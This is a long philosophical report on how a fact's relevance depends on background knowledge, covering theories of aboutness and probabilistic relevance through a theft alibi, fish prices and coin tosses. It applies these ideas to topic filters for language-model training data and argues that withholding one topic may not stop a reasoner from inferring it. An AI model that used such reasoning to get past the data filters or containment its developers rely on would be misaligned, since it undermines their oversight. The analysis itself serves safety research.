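# Why information is not confined to one topic: relevance, background knowledge and containment

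## The claim and the terms needed to state it

Whether a fact is evidence on a question depends on what else the reasoner knows. Philosophers of science and lawyers widely accept this. It means that information about one topic can support conclusions about another, even when the two share no subject or vocabulary. A stronger claim is that any fact can bear on any question. How far that claim is true matters to anyone who tries to keep people or machines from reaching a conclusion by withholding information on one topic while leaving the rest available.

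### A train and a theft

Money has gone missing from an office, and an investigator puts the probability that Ana took it at 20%. The investigator then learns that the railway cancelled the 17:40 train that day. So far, the probability should stay at 20%, because railways cancel trains for reasons like signal faults and missing drivers, and they do so as often when Ana has stolen something as when she has not.

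Now suppose the investigator finds in the file a statement by Ana that she was on the 17:40 when the money disappeared, and that this unchecked alibi by itself leaves the figure at 20%. How much the cancellation changes that figure now depends on how often people in Ana's position name a train that did not run. A guilty person has to invent the journey, and we will assume that she names a cancelled train 10% of the time. An innocent person did travel, but we will assume that she misremembers and names a cancelled train 1% of the time.

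In a thousand investigations like this one, 200 suspects would be guilty, and 20 of them would name a cancelled train. Of the 800 innocent suspects, 8 would do the same. So 20 of the 28 suspects who name a cancelled train would be guilty, and learning of the cancellation raises the investigator's probability that Ana is guilty from 20% to about 71%. If the train had run, the probability would have fallen to about 18.5% (180 guilty suspects out of 972), which helps Ana only a little because most liars would also have passed that check.

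The facts about the railway are the same in both calculations. A fact about trains now counts heavily against Ana because the investigator has learned one more thing about her.

### Probability, evidence and relevance

The percentages are degrees of belief, which philosophers also call credences: numbers for how confident a reasoner is, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two rules for them that most Bayesians, the philosophers and statisticians who reason with such numbers, accept. Credences in a complete list of mutually exclusive possibilities must not be negative and must add up to 1. When new evidence arrives, the reasoner drops every possibility that conflicts with it to zero and scales up the others by a common factor until they add up to 1 again. With Ana's statement in the file, the investigator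 has four possibilities to deal with:

| Possibility | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Ana guilty, 17:40 cancelled | 2% | 71.4% |
| Ana guilty, 17:40 ran | 18% | 0% |
| Ana innocent, 17:40 cancelled | 0.8% | 28.6% |
| Ana innocent, 17:40 ran | 79.2% | 0% |

The two remaining rows keep their ratio of 2 to 0.8 because the news gives no reason to favour one over the other. The 71.4% is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing if another is true. It is written P(guilty | cancelled) and equals the probability of both guilt and cancellation divided by the probability of cancellation, which is 0.02 / 0.028.

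The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) gives the usual probabilistic definition, on which E is evidence for a hypothesis H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H), and evidence against H if P(H | E) is smaller. This notation leaves out background knowledge, K, which is everything a reasoner already knows or believes when a new fact arrives. Ana's case depended on background knowledge, so the comparison should be between P(H | E, K) and P(H | K). A fact is relevant to a question, given some background knowledge, if learning the fact raises or lowers the probability of some answer. The cancellation is relevant to Ana's guilt if K contains her statement and irrelevant if it does not. Whether the cancellation is relevant has no answer until K is specified.

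"Knows or believes" is meant to include false beliefs and the reasoner's probabilities. An investigator who thought that innocent travellers name cancelled trains as often as liars do would put 10% on both sides of the calculation and learn nothing from the cancellation, even with the same papers in the file. Bayesians disagree about how far rationality determines such starting numbers, but relevance depends on the numbers wherever they come from.

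Facts like the one Ana stated recur throughout this subject, so this report calls them linking facts. A linking fact is an item of background knowledge that connects a piece of evidence with a question it would otherwise not bear on. Lawyers routinely deal with linking facts. Under Rule 401 in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2011), evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and the fact matters to the case. The advisory committee's note on the rule adds that relevancy is "not an inherent characteristic" of an item of evidence and exists only as a relation between the item and the matter to be proved. The note also describes a "conditional" relevancy. For example, if one side relies on a spoken statement to show that somebody had notice of a danger, the statement proves nothing unless that person heard it, so the linking fact is that the person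 heard it.

One fact can have several links, and they can lead to different conclusions. In *Evidence and Hypothesis*, the philosopher Helen Longino (1979) describes two men who walk into a house, see a grey hat on the bannister and conclude that Jones is there. One knows nobody else with a hat of that shade, and the other knows that Jones always tosses his hat on the bannister in just that way. If the second man instead believed that Smith did this, the same hat would be evidence to him that Smith is in the house. Longino compares such beliefs to oxygen, which a struck match needs to light but which nobody mentions.

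The same switch is possible in Ana's case. Suppose that the alibi in the file belongs to her colleague Ben, that one of the two is the thief, and that the investigator initially assigns a 20% probability to Ana's guilt and 80% to Ben's. If Ben is the thief, the chance that the train in his alibi was cancelled is 10%; if Ana is, it is 1%. Learning of the cancellation now lowers the probability that Ana is guilty from 20% to about 2.4%.

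How much a fact changes the probability of a hypothesis depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the fact if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For Ana's cancelled train the ratio is 10% to 1%, or 10:1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* gives an example from the legal scholar Richard Lempert in which the blood at a crime scene is type A, as is the blood of the accused and of half the suspect population. The ratio is then 1.0 to 0.5, or 2:1, which raises a probability of 20% to 33%. A fact with a ratio of 1:1 leaves the probability unchanged, which is what irrelevance means on this account.

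Some critics think the definition is too broad. Peter Achinstein's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is the news that the Olympic champion Mark Spitz went swimming. This raises the probability that he has just drowned, but it is hardly evidence that he has. Others think the definition is too narrow. The legal scholar Ronald Allen imagines a defendant who drove to a certain town. The prosecution says he went to commit a murder, and the defence says he went to visit his mother. The drive fits both stories equally well, so its ratio should be 1:1, yet any court would hear about it. Allen's objection looks weaker than Achinstein's because the two stories are not the only possibilities. The defendant would also be innocent if he had stayed at home, and the drive rules that out.

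Achinstein is probably right about the ordinary word "evidence", but the weak definition is more useful for tracing what a reasoner could conclude from a piece of information, because many small shifts can add up to a large one. Under that definition, a fact is relevant whether it moves a probability from 20% to 71% or from 20% to 20.001%. But arguments about containment often depend on the size of the shift, so they need more than the label "relevant".

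### Three readings of the claim

The claim that any fact can bear on any question has no definite meaning until someone specifies the background knowledge, which they can do in at least three ways.

(a) For any fact and any question, some possible background knowledge, true or false, would make the fact relevant to the question.

(b) For any fact and any question, the fact is relevant to the question given some true background knowledge that does not already settle the question.

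(c) For any fact and any question, a given reasoner has, or can get, background knowledge that makes the fact relevant to the question.

In each reading, the background knowledge may differ from one pair of fact and question to the next, so no single body of knowledge has to connect everything with everything else.

The possible-background reading, (a), is easy to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the accused's favourite colour as its example of an irrelevant fact, provided the circumstances are not highly unusual, but unusual circumstances are easy to invent. In another of Longino's examples, a mother takes the red spots on her daughter's stomach as a sign of measles because a fortune teller told her to expect the disease if spots appeared on a given day. An investigator with the same faith in fortune tellers could hear from one that the thief's favourite colour is blue,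 and Ana's favourite colour would then count for or against her. Reading (a) allows this even if the investigator's belief is foolish.

The true-background reading, (b), rules out the fortune teller unless she happens to be right. The link must hold in the world, but nobody has to know about it. Koplik spots, small white spots inside the mouth, are a reliable sign of measles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they presumably were one long before medicine discovered the connection. A true background linking the spots with the disease therefore existed before any doctor had it. The background must not already settle the question, because new information can't change the probabilities of a reasoner who is certain of the answer. For example, the timetable can't make someone who has watched a recording of Ana emptying the safe any more certain that she did it.

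The available-background reading, (c), is about particular people and machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a doctor who has never had the chance to learn what Koplik spots indicate would be unreasonable to grow more confident of measles on seeing them. It therefore distinguishes indicator evidence, which is a reliable sign whether or not anyone recognises it, from normative evidence, which gives a particular person a reason to believe. Likewise, the railway clerk who cancelled the 17:40 knows everything about the cancellation and can conclude nothing about the theft. But the clerk might be able to get Ana's statement from a newspaper or a friend in the police. "Can get" therefore covers a wide range, from reading one more page to years of research, and a reasoner who has every necessary premise may still lack the time or skill to combine them.

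Readings (a) and (b) are logical claims, which a proof can settle without evidence about what people know. Reading (c) is an empirical claim about reasoners, and testing it requires finding out what they know, what they can look up and how much they can work out. A proof that a connecting background exists therefore doesn't show that anybody has it. Conversely, the clerk's failure to see a connection between the timetable and the theft is evidence about what the clerk knows, but it shows very little about what a detective could do with the timetable.

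### The question for containment

Containment means keeping a reasoner, human or machine, from reaching certain conclusions or abilities by restricting what it receives. One obvious way to attempt this is a topic filter, a rule that withholds or removes data according to what the data is about. Large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, acquire most of what they know from enormous collections of text, and developers increasingly filter these collections before training, according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a series of classifiers to remove documents containing knowledge used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and tested whether a model trained on the rest would durably lack it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that was seemingly absent from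 their training data. But it also notes that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, so a model may have read what it appeared to work out. Even if a filter made no mistakes, and every remaining document really was about something harmless, what would that show about the conclusions that can be drawn from the data? In Ana's case, a perfect filter would pass the timetable, which is only about trains. Whether its recipient can use it to reach a conclusion about the theft depends on whether they have the alibi or can find it, which cannot be determined by inspecting the timetable.

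## What makes a statement about something

Describing a timetable as only about trains assumes that it has a definite subject matter. A statement's subject matter is what it is about, which depends on its content and not on what anyone can infer from it. Philosophers have tried to define subject matter exactly since the 1930s, but the early definitions kept implying that every statement is about everything.

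### Ryle, Goodman and the trouble with consequences

Gilbert Ryle's paper "About" (1933) distinguished several meanings of the word. The simplest, which Hart quotes in *Aboutness* (1981), is that a sentence is about whatever its grammatical subject names. "Ana sold Ben the car" would then be about Ana, and "Ben bought the car from Ana" would be about Ben, although both describe the same sale. Hart objects that logically equivalent sentences ought to be about the same things. "All men are mortal" and "All non-mortals are non-men" are equivalent but have different grammatical subjects.

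In "About" (1961), Nelson Goodman used a statement's logical consequences, instead of its grammar, to determine what it is about. According to *Goodman's 'About'* (2024), a study of the paper's origins, he may have got the idea from a parenthetical remark by Ryle. The first version of the idea is that a statement is about Ana if some statement that mentions Ana follows from it.

This fails because every statement has endless consequences. For example, "The railway cancelled the 17:40" implies "The railway cancelled the 17:40 or Ana is a thief", because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its halves is. That consequence mentions Ana, so the original statement would be about Ana. The same reasoning would make it about anything else that has a name.

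Goodman's repair was to replace Ana's name with other names and check whether the consequence still follows. The cancellation also implies that the railway cancelled the 17:40 or Ben is a thief, and the same goes for everyone else. Goodman doesn't count a consequence that holds equally of everyone, because it gives no information about Ana in particular. "Ana took the money" implies that Ana took something but doesn't imply that everyone did, so that consequence counts and the statement is about Ana.

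Goodman then found that a description of one thing can contain the name of another. From "Aroostook County grows potatoes" it follows that everything that is a State and contains Aroostook County contains a county that grows potatoes. The phrase "State and contains Aroostook County" picks out Maine, and the consequence doesn't always follow if we replace the whole phrase with another. So the statement seems to be about Maine, and similar phrases would make it about anything else that contains the county. But the consequence still follows if we replace only "State" with any other noun, so the inference doesn't depend on that word. He therefore disqualified a consequence if it still follows after such a replacement in any part of the phrase. He called a statement "absolutely" about a thing if at least one of its consequences passes this test for that thing.

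Goodman keeps Maine out, even though Aroostook County is in Maine, because he was worried about combining two tempting rules. The first is that talk about a part is talk about the whole, and the second is that talk about a whole is talk about its parts. Together they would make any statement about Maine also about the world, and therefore about Hawaii. Hawke (2017), in *Theories of Aboutness*, keeps the first rule and drops the second. His counterexample is the remark that driving above 65 miles per hour on the highway is illegal. The remark is about the law, and copyright is part of the law, but nobody would say it was about copyright.

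Goodman still counted "Aroostook County grows potatoes" as about Maine, but only relative to a second statement, "Aroostook County is in Maine". The second statement serves as a linking fact, as Ana's alibi did for the cancelled train. Hart thinks that Goodman never gave a good reason for introducing relative aboutness, but Goodman needed it to answer his critics. Nicholas Rescher argued that even under the repaired definition, a statement about one person is also about everyone else. "Ana is a thief" seems to imply that somebody other than Ben is a thief. It doesn't imply that for each person there is some other person who is a thief, which would require two thieves. So by Goodman's test, "Ana is a thief" is about Ben. Goodman replied that the inference needs the extra premise that Ana and Ben are different people, which isn't a truth of logic, because one person can have two names. The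 statement is therefore about Ben only relative to that premise. Hart accepts this reply, and it does seem to meet the objection.

A harder problem is that Goodman's method depends on vocabulary. Suppose the people of a fishing port have a word for storms but none for high prices. They also have the word "matched", for days with both a storm and a high price and for days with neither. They can express everything that English speakers can, but to report that the price is high they have to say "There was a storm if and only if the day was matched", and no rewording in their language removes "storm". If a statement is about whatever its indispensable words stand for, their report of a high price is about storms. *Exploring Essential Occurrence* (Humberstone 2025) gives the logical form of the problem. Even if every sentence in each of two languages has an exact translation in the other, a word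 can be indispensable to a sentence in one language while its counterpart is dispensable in the translation.

### Lewis's cells

David Lewis's account relies on possible worlds rather than words. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been. In a later paper, *Things qua Truthmakers*, Lewis explains that a subject matter is anything that encodes which pairs of worlds are exactly alike in a given respect. Grouping the worlds that are alike in that respect divides all the worlds into non-overlapping cells. For the number of stars, one cell holds all the worlds with no stars, the next all the worlds with exactly one, and so on. A statement is wholly about a subject matter if its truth value never varies within a cell. "There are more than three stars" is therefore wholly about the number of stars, but "There are more than three stars and Jane is a lawyer" is not, because worlds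 with the same number of stars can differ in whether Jane is a lawyer.

In the fishing port, let the first subject matter be the weather at sea last night, simplified to whether there was a storm, and the second be the price of fish this morning, simplified to whether it is high. "There was a storm" is true throughout one weather cell and false throughout the other, so it is wholly about the weather. "There was a storm or the price is high" follows from that statement but is not wholly about the weather, because in the cell without a storm its truth depends on the price. Goodman had to sort the consequences of a statement into those that count and those that don't. Lewis's definition doesn't use consequences, so the "or" statements that follow from a statement don't affect what it is about. The word "matched" makes no difference either, because the worlds in which fish is expensive are the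 same worlds whatever the locals call them.

Lewis wanted the definition for a problem about science. In *Statements partly about observation*, Lewis (1988) describes how a strict empiricist might hold that only statements entirely about observation have meaning. Theoretical science would then be meaningless, along with the metaphysics that the empiricist meant to reject. The cells make "entirely about observation" precise, since a statement meets this condition when it has the same truth value in any two worlds that look the same to every observer.

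The account works poorly for mathematics. "2 + 2 = 4" is true in every world, so its truth value never varies within any cell of any subject matter. This means it counts as wholly about every subject matter, including the weather at sea. For necessary truths, the account therefore gives the result that Goodman worked to avoid. Lewis conceded that his conception does not "apply usefully to aboutness in mathematics or philosophy".

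Lewis's account also has trouble with partial aboutness. "There was a storm and the price is high" ought to be partly about the weather. Lewis comes closest to giving this statement its own subject matter by dividing the worlds into those where it is true and those where it is false. The second group includes both stormy nights with cheap fish and calm nights, so this division doesn't contain the division between storm and no storm. Lewis tried several definitions of partial aboutness, and Hawke reports that they ran into many difficulties.

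### What Yablo and Fine change

Stephen Yablo's book *Aboutness* (2014) adds the ways in which a statement can be true or false. "There was a storm and the price is high" has one basic way to be true (both halves hold) and two basic ways to be false (there was no storm, or the price isn't high). For Yablo, these ways make up the statement's subject matter, and one subject matter contains another if each item in the smaller follows from some item in the larger. "There was a storm" has two items, storm and no storm. The first follows from both halves holding, and the second is already one of the longer statement's items. This gives the right result, that the longer statement is partly about the weather.

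Hawke finds several faults in this. If we change "and" to "or", the basic ways for the statement to be true are a storm and a high price, and the basic way for it to be false is neither. "Neither" doesn't follow from any single item on the "and" list, so Yablo's "and" statement doesn't contain the subject matter of its "or" counterpart. But it is hard to think of a conversation in which the "and" statement would be on topic and the "or" statement would not. Another fault is that logically equivalent statements still get the same subject matter. Hawke adapts an example from John Perry to show why that matters. Suppose Jack made Jill fall down a hill. It doesn't seem to follow that he made it true both that she fell and that 2 + 2 = 4, because he did nothing to make 2 + 2 equal 4. Yet "Jill fell" and "Jill fell and 2 + 2 = 4" are true in exactly the same worlds, so the difference must lie elsewhere,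 and topic is the natural candidate.

Kit Fine's account uses states, which are parts of reality smaller than worlds, and it allows impossible states. A state makes a statement true only if it contains nothing irrelevant to that statement. "2 + 2 = 4" and "Jones is Jones" are true in the same worlds, but different states make them true, so they can differ in topic. *On the Notion of Aboutness in Logical Semantics* credits Fine with explaining how necessary sentences can differ in what they are about. Fine defines a statement's subject matter as the fusion of all the states that would make it true and all those that would make it false. Negating a statement therefore doesn't change its subject matter, and joining two statements with "and" or "or" combines their subject matters.

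The fusion is hard to picture, since it makes "Jane is a lawyer" about an impossible situation in which she both is and isn't one. Hawke objects to this and proposes that a subject matter is a set of yes-or-no issues, with a complex statement collecting the issues of its simplest parts. He tests the theories against twelve constraints drawn from ordinary judgements about whether a remark is on topic. His own theory and Fine's meet all twelve, while Lewis's, Yablo's, Perry's and William Parry's each violate at least one. Hawke chose the constraints himself and calls them defeasible, so his results don't settle which theory is right.

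These disputes concern necessary truths, logical equivalents and how "and" and "or" combine topics, so they matter little for ordinary reports of fact. All of these accounts can classify "There was a storm" as about the weather and not about fish. None of them uses probabilities to decide what a statement is about. Lewis's cells show which combinations of weather and price are possible, but not how probable each one is.

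### Storms and the price of fish

Two subject matters are logically independent if every cell of one overlaps every cell of the other, so no answer about the first excludes any answer about the second. The weather and the fish price are independent because both a storm and a calm night can come with or without a high price. Humberstone (2000), in *Parts and Partitions*, builds a notion of logical independence on Lewis's cells.

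Now suppose that the probability of a storm is 0.25. After a storm the price is high with probability 0.8, because most boats stayed in port, and otherwise with probability 0.2. The four combinations then have these probabilities:

| | Price high | Price not high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| No storm | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Total | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

A fish buyer who has heard nothing about the night should put the probability of a high price at 0.35. Learning that there was a storm leaves only the first row, so the probability rises to 0.20/0.25, or 0.8. A statement wholly about the weather has therefore more than doubled the probability of an answer to a question about fish. "There was no storm" is also wholly about the weather, and it lowers the probability to 0.2. Conversely, someone who learns only that the price is high should raise the probability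 of a storm from 0.25 to about 0.57.

In a second port, freezer lorries bring in the fish, and the price is high with probability 0.35 whatever the weather. The same four combinations of weather and price are possible there, and "There was a storm" is still wholly about the weather, but it leaves the probability of a high price at 0.35. The two ports differ only in their probabilities, so knowing the subject matter is not enough to tell in which port the weather report is useful to a fish buyer.

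If a storm has probability 0.25 and high prices have probability 0.35, logical independence allows the probability of both to be anything from 0 to 0.25. The storm is strictly irrelevant to the price only if that probability is exactly 0.0875. Irrelevance may still be common in practice. The lorries are a good reason to expect a probability of 0.0875, or one so close to it that no buyer could profit from the difference.

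### Is the claim false as worded?

If "about" means what Goodman, Lewis and the others were trying to define, then "There was a storm" is about only the weather at sea, and the claim that information is never about just one topic is false.

Every statement is about several topics at once. "There was a storm" is about the weather at sea and also about the weather in general, just as a remark about Maine is about New England. By Lewis's definition, it is even wholly about the weather and the fish price taken together, because its truth value doesn't vary within the smaller cells we get by combining the two. But this doesn't help here, because a statement about the combined subject of weather and fish prices may still not be about fish prices.

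Widening "about" to cover whatever somebody could infer from a statement would save the slogan but cause worse problems. The same sentence would be about fish in the first port but not in the second, and about fish to a buyer but not to a tourist who knows nothing of the trade. Since some possible background knowledge can link almost any fact with any question, this wider meaning would also bring back the problem that everything is about everything.

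The better reply is that people who make the claim usually mean "carries information about" rather than "is about". We say that tree rings carry information about rainfall centuries ago, although nobody thinks that rainfall is the topic of a tree trunk. In that sense, "There was a storm" carries information about the price of fish for a reader who knows how the port works. The claim should therefore be that a statement can be wholly about one subject matter and still be evidence on another. A statement can also be about a subject without carrying information about it. For example, "The price is either high or not" is about the price, at least on Fine's account and Hawke's, but gives a buyer no information.

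So the objection refutes the slogan but doesn't help someone who wants to keep the price secret. If a censor in the first port deleted every sentence about fish prices, even the useless ones, but left the weather reports, a buyer who read about the storm would still arrive at 0.8.

### What a document is about

The philosophers' examples are single sentences. Topic filters, such as the classifiers developers use to clean language models' training data, usually handle whole documents, whose topics are harder to determine. Librarians have long worked on this problem because they must decide which headings to file a book under.

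Librarians credit Robert Fairthorne with introducing the word "aboutness" to their field in 1969. He pointed out that part of a document can be about something the whole is not, and that a document is usually not about everything it mentions. A cookery book may mention cows, Tuscany and the cook's grandmother without being about any of them. Fine's rule, which combines the subject matters of the parts, may work for sentences joined by "and", but it would give the cookery book hundreds of topics. A label for the whole document can also leave out the topic of a passage inside it.

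Patrick Wilson, in *Two Kinds of Power* (1968), described four ways in which a librarian might look for the subject of a text. Suppose the text is a harbour master's log. The librarian could ask what the writer was trying to do, which might be to defend his decisions to close the harbour. She could ask what stands out, which might be one terrible storm. She could count what the log refers to most often, which could well be mooring fees. Or she could look for a topic, such as the daily use of the quay, that holds the log together and explains what the writer included and left out. Wilson saw no reason to expect these methods to agree, or to think that one of them always finds the true subject. Two indexers who both understand the log can therefore file it under different headings.

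In the 1970s John Hutchins recommended the term "aboutness" over "subject", partly to escape such philosophical problems. He advised indexers to focus less on summarising everything in a text and more on what readers must already know to understand it. Someone who wants to learn about a topic usually knows a little about it already, and needs a text that starts from there. Birger Hjørland replied in the 1990s that both words have the same problems. He thought a document's subjects are its potential to give people knowledge, which an indexer has to judge with likely users in mind.

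Hjørland's proposal would place the harbour log under fish prices even if it never mentions them, because an economic historian could use its storm dates to help reconstruct the port's prices. That may be sensible in a library, where an extra heading does little harm and may help someone find the book. But a filter that followed the same rule would have to remove the log and any other document from which some reader could work out the price. To find those documents, its designers would need to know what the readers already know.

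## Relevance as a relation to background knowledge

E is relevant to H given background knowledge K if P(H | E and K) differs from P(H | K), so whether a fact is relevant can depend on what the reader already knows. Philosophers have used versions of this definition for about a century. Several have tried to make it stricter, but their attempts tended to make every fact relevant to every question.

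### Keynes and mixed evidence

The economist John Maynard Keynes was among the first to discuss relevance in terms of probability. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he held that propositions are true or false, while "certain" and "probable" describe how strongly a person's knowledge entitles them to believe a proposition. On this view, every probability is relative to what somebody knows, so background knowledge K was part of his theory from the start.

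Keynes preferred a stricter definition because the simple one can treat a body of evidence as irrelevant even when each part is relevant. Suppose one witness saw Ana near the safe and an equally reliable witness saw her in the canteen at the same time. Either statement alone would change the probability that she took the money, but the two together may leave it at 20%. The simple definition then counts the combined testimony as irrelevant. Keynes thought the testimony still added what he called "weight" to the argument, which increases as relevant evidence accumulates, even if the probability doesn't change.

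On his stricter definition, E is irrelevant to H only if nothing that follows from E changes the probability of H. Fazio and Mascella (2023), in *Some Remarks on the Logic of Probabilistic Relevance*, restate this with the background knowledge K included. E is relevant to H given K if E and K together imply something that K alone does not, and that changes the probability of H given K. The combined testimony now counts as relevant, because each witness's statement follows from it.

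### Carnap's objection

Goodman's first definition of aboutness failed because every statement has endless consequences, and Keynes's definition of relevance fails for the same reason. In *Belief Revision and Relevance*, the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors (1991) reports a proof from Rudolf Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) that Keynes's definition makes every fact except logical truths relevant to every open question.

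In Ana's case, suppose that before the investigator finds her alibi, the probability of her guilt is 20%, the probability that the railway cancelled the 17:40 is 5%, and the two are independent. The cancellation implies the statement "the railway cancelled the 17:40 or Ana is guilty", which has a probability of 24% (5% plus 20%, minus the 1% counted twice). Ana's guilt accounts for 20 of those 24 percentage points, so an investigator who learned only this statement would raise the probability of her guilt from 20% to about 83%. The cancellation is therefore relevant to the theft by Keynes's definition.

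The cancellation also implies that the railway cancelled the 17:40 or Ana is innocent. An investigator who learned only that would lower the probability of her guilt to about 1.2%. Together the two "or" statements are equivalent to the cancellation and leave the probability at 20%. We can divide any irrelevant fact this way into a part that supports a hypothesis and a part that counts against it, so on Keynes's definition everything is mixed evidence about everything else.

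Carnap also had to deal with an ambiguity in the word "confirmed". As Salmon explains in *Confirmation and Relevance*, it can mean that evidence makes a hypothesis highly probable or that evidence makes it more probable than it was. Karl Popper illustrated the difference with a die. Learning that the number is even raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3 and lowers the probability of not rolling a six from 5/6 to 2/3. The evidence supports a six, but a six is still less likely than not. Carnap admitted that the first edition of his book had mixed the two meanings, and he separated them in the preface to the second. Relevance concerns only the change in probability, so a relevant fact can leave a hypothesis very unlikely.

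### Gärdenfors's repair

Gärdenfors (1978), in *On the logic of relevance*, showed that Keynes's problem does not depend on probabilities. Keynes wanted a body of evidence to be relevant whenever a part of it is. Gärdenfors added a few rules that seem harmless: any open hypothesis is relevant to itself, a statement is relevant if and only if its negation is, and logically equivalent statements are equally relevant. Keynes's requirement and these rules together again make every fact relevant to every open question.

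Ana's guilt is relevant to whether she is guilty, and so is its negation, her innocence. By Keynes's requirement, "Ana is innocent and the 17:40 ran" is also relevant, because her innocence is part of it. The negation of that statement, "Ana is guilty or the 17:40 did not run", must then be relevant too. By Keynes's requirement again, it remains relevant when we add "the 17:40 did not run". But the combined statement is equivalent to "the 17:40 did not run" alone, since the "or" statement is automatically true if the train did not run. Whether the train ran is therefore relevant to whether Ana is guilty, and the same argument works for other statements and other questions.

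Gärdenfors therefore gave up Keynes's requirement but kept the rule that two irrelevant facts must be irrelevant together. The simple definition breaks this rule in Ana's case, where the alibi and the cancellation each leave the probability of her guilt at 20% but together raise it to 71%. Under his amended definition, E is irrelevant to H only if learning E would leave the probability of H unchanged and would not make any currently irrelevant fact relevant. The cancellation was therefore relevant to the theft before the investigator opened the file, because learning of it would make the alibi relevant.

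Someone who releases a harmless fact today may not know what its readers will learn tomorrow, and his amendment addresses that real worry. But the simple definition can also account for this if K is explicit. It then gives one result for before the investigator opens the file and another for after, which is more informative than calling the cancellation relevant throughout.

Both definitions need one more correction, for facts the reasoner already knows. If the investigator already knows about the cancellation, its probability is 1 and learning it again changes nothing, so it would count as irrelevant to everything, including Ana's guilt. Gärdenfors suggests removing the known fact from the reasoner's beliefs, changing the rest as little as possible, and asking what difference adding it back would make. For a known fact, K should therefore be what the reasoner would know without it.

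### A connecting background always exists

The simple definition is enough to prove that, for almost any fact and any question, some background knowledge connects the two. Suppose one person tosses a fair coin in Lisbon and another tosses one in Oslo. Let E be "The Lisbon coin landed heads" and H be "The Oslo coin landed heads". Each has a probability of one half, and without further information, learning E does not change the probability of H.

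Now let K be "not (E and not H)", which rules out heads in Lisbon with tails in Oslo. Three equally likely combinations remain, and the Oslo coin shows heads in two of them, so P(H | K) is 2/3. Learning E leaves only the combination with heads in both cities, so P(H | E and K) is 1. E is therefore relevant to H given K.

K alone raised the probability of H from 1/2 to 2/3, so someone might object that K was already evidence for H. We can avoid this objection by letting K be "E and H have the same truth value", which means that the coins landed the same way up. The two remaining combinations, heads in both cities and tails in both, are equally likely, so K alone leaves the probability of H at 1/2. E alone also leaves it at 1/2, but E and K together make H certain.

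| Lisbon | Oslo | Not heads in Lisbon with tails in Oslo | Coins landed the same way up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | True | True |
| Heads | Tails | False | False |
| Tails | Heads | True | False |
| Tails | Tails | True | True |

If both coins landed heads, both backgrounds are true. If the Lisbon coin landed heads and the Oslo coin tails, the true background "The coins landed on different sides" leads just as reliably to the right answer. So the proof doesn't depend on giving the reasoner false beliefs. Neither background answers the question before the reasoner learns E.

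The same method works for other facts and questions. If E and H are logically independent and neither is certain, the background "not (E and not H)" leaves H open until we learn E, and then H becomes certain. If they are not logically independent, E changes the probability of H without any added background. The exceptions are facts that were already certain, such as "2 + 2 = 4". No background can make them relevant to anything, because learning them never rules out a possibility. For ordinary facts and open questions, the claim can be proved both when any possible background is allowed and when the background must be true.

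The background statement that by itself leaves the probability of H unchanged can also be adapted to unequal probabilities. In Ana's case, the probability of guilt is 20% and that of a cancellation is 5%. Suppose that somebody also draws one ball from a bag of nineteen, one of which is red. The background statement can then be "Either Ana is guilty and the railway cancelled the train, or she is innocent, the train ran and the ball was red". The first possibility has a probability of 1% and the second 4%, so the statement by itself leaves the probability of her guilt at 20%, but together with the cancellation it makes her guilt certain.

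This is a problem for Gärdenfors's amended definition. The cancellation would make this odd statement relevant to the theft, so the definition counts the cancellation itself as relevant to the theft, even if Ana never gave an alibi. With other odds for the draw, the same construction works for any two facts that are neither certain nor impossible. Gärdenfors points to a small finite example in which his definition leaves some facts irrelevant, but that can happen only if the language cannot describe the necessary draws. Otherwise, his definition again makes everything relevant to everything.

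### Rigged backgrounds

The obvious objection is that these backgrounds are chosen to produce the desired result. In *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens*, Fitelson and Hawthorne consider a similar claim, that relative to at least one possible background, an object with two properties supports a generalisation linking those properties. They think this claim is too weak to be very useful, because the background may contain little more than the conditional "If the evidence is true, so is the hypothesis".

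Such background knowledge may also be impossible to get without learning the answer. To find out that the coins landed the same way up, somebody normally has to look at the Oslo coin, and anyone who has looked at it doesn't need to infer how it landed from the Lisbon coin.

A linking fact is non-trivial if the reasoner can have grounds for it that do not depend on H. Ana's alibi meets this condition. Without knowing whether she is guilty, the police can ask her for her statement and can estimate how often honest travellers name the wrong train by studying people unconnected with the theft.

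The condition fails if the investigator has watched a recording of Ana emptying the safe and infers from this that either the 17:40 ran or Ana is guilty. This statement is true, and it implies that she is guilty if the train was cancelled. But the investigator accepts it only because the recording shows that she is guilty, so news of the cancellation adds nothing to the evidence against her.

The wording of a linking fact doesn't show which kind it is. "If there was a storm last night, the price of fish is high this morning" could be based on ten years of market records or on a glance at this morning's price board. Only a buyer who relies on the old records can learn about the price from the storm.

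Grounds can also fail because they depend on E being false. If the probability of Ana's guilt is 20% and the probability of a cancellation is 5%, the statement "The 17:40 ran or Ana is guilty" has a probability of 96%, mostly because the train probably ran. If the investigator then learns that the railway cancelled the train, the statement's probability drops to 20%, the probability that Ana is guilty. The investigator should then stop believing the statement rather than treat it as grounds for arresting her. A useful linking fact must therefore still be probable after the investigator learns E.

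Testimony complicates the condition. A friend who has seen both coins could send a message that they landed the same way up without revealing which way. The recipient doesn't know H, but can infer it from the message after learning how the Lisbon coin landed. The grounds for this link depend on H, but only for the friend. Someone trying to protect a secret therefore can't dismiss every rigged link, since a person who knows the secret could make one and pass it on. But nobody can discover the secret through such a link without help from someone who knows it.

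The claim that any fact can bear on any question is much less secure if we require non-trivial grounds for believing the background that connects them. The proof provides a connecting background for every pair, but no independent grounds for believing it. For two fair coins tossed in different cities, there are probably no such grounds. Whether other pairs of facts have a non-trivial link depends on how the world connects them, which logic can't settle.

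### Background that reverses the evidence

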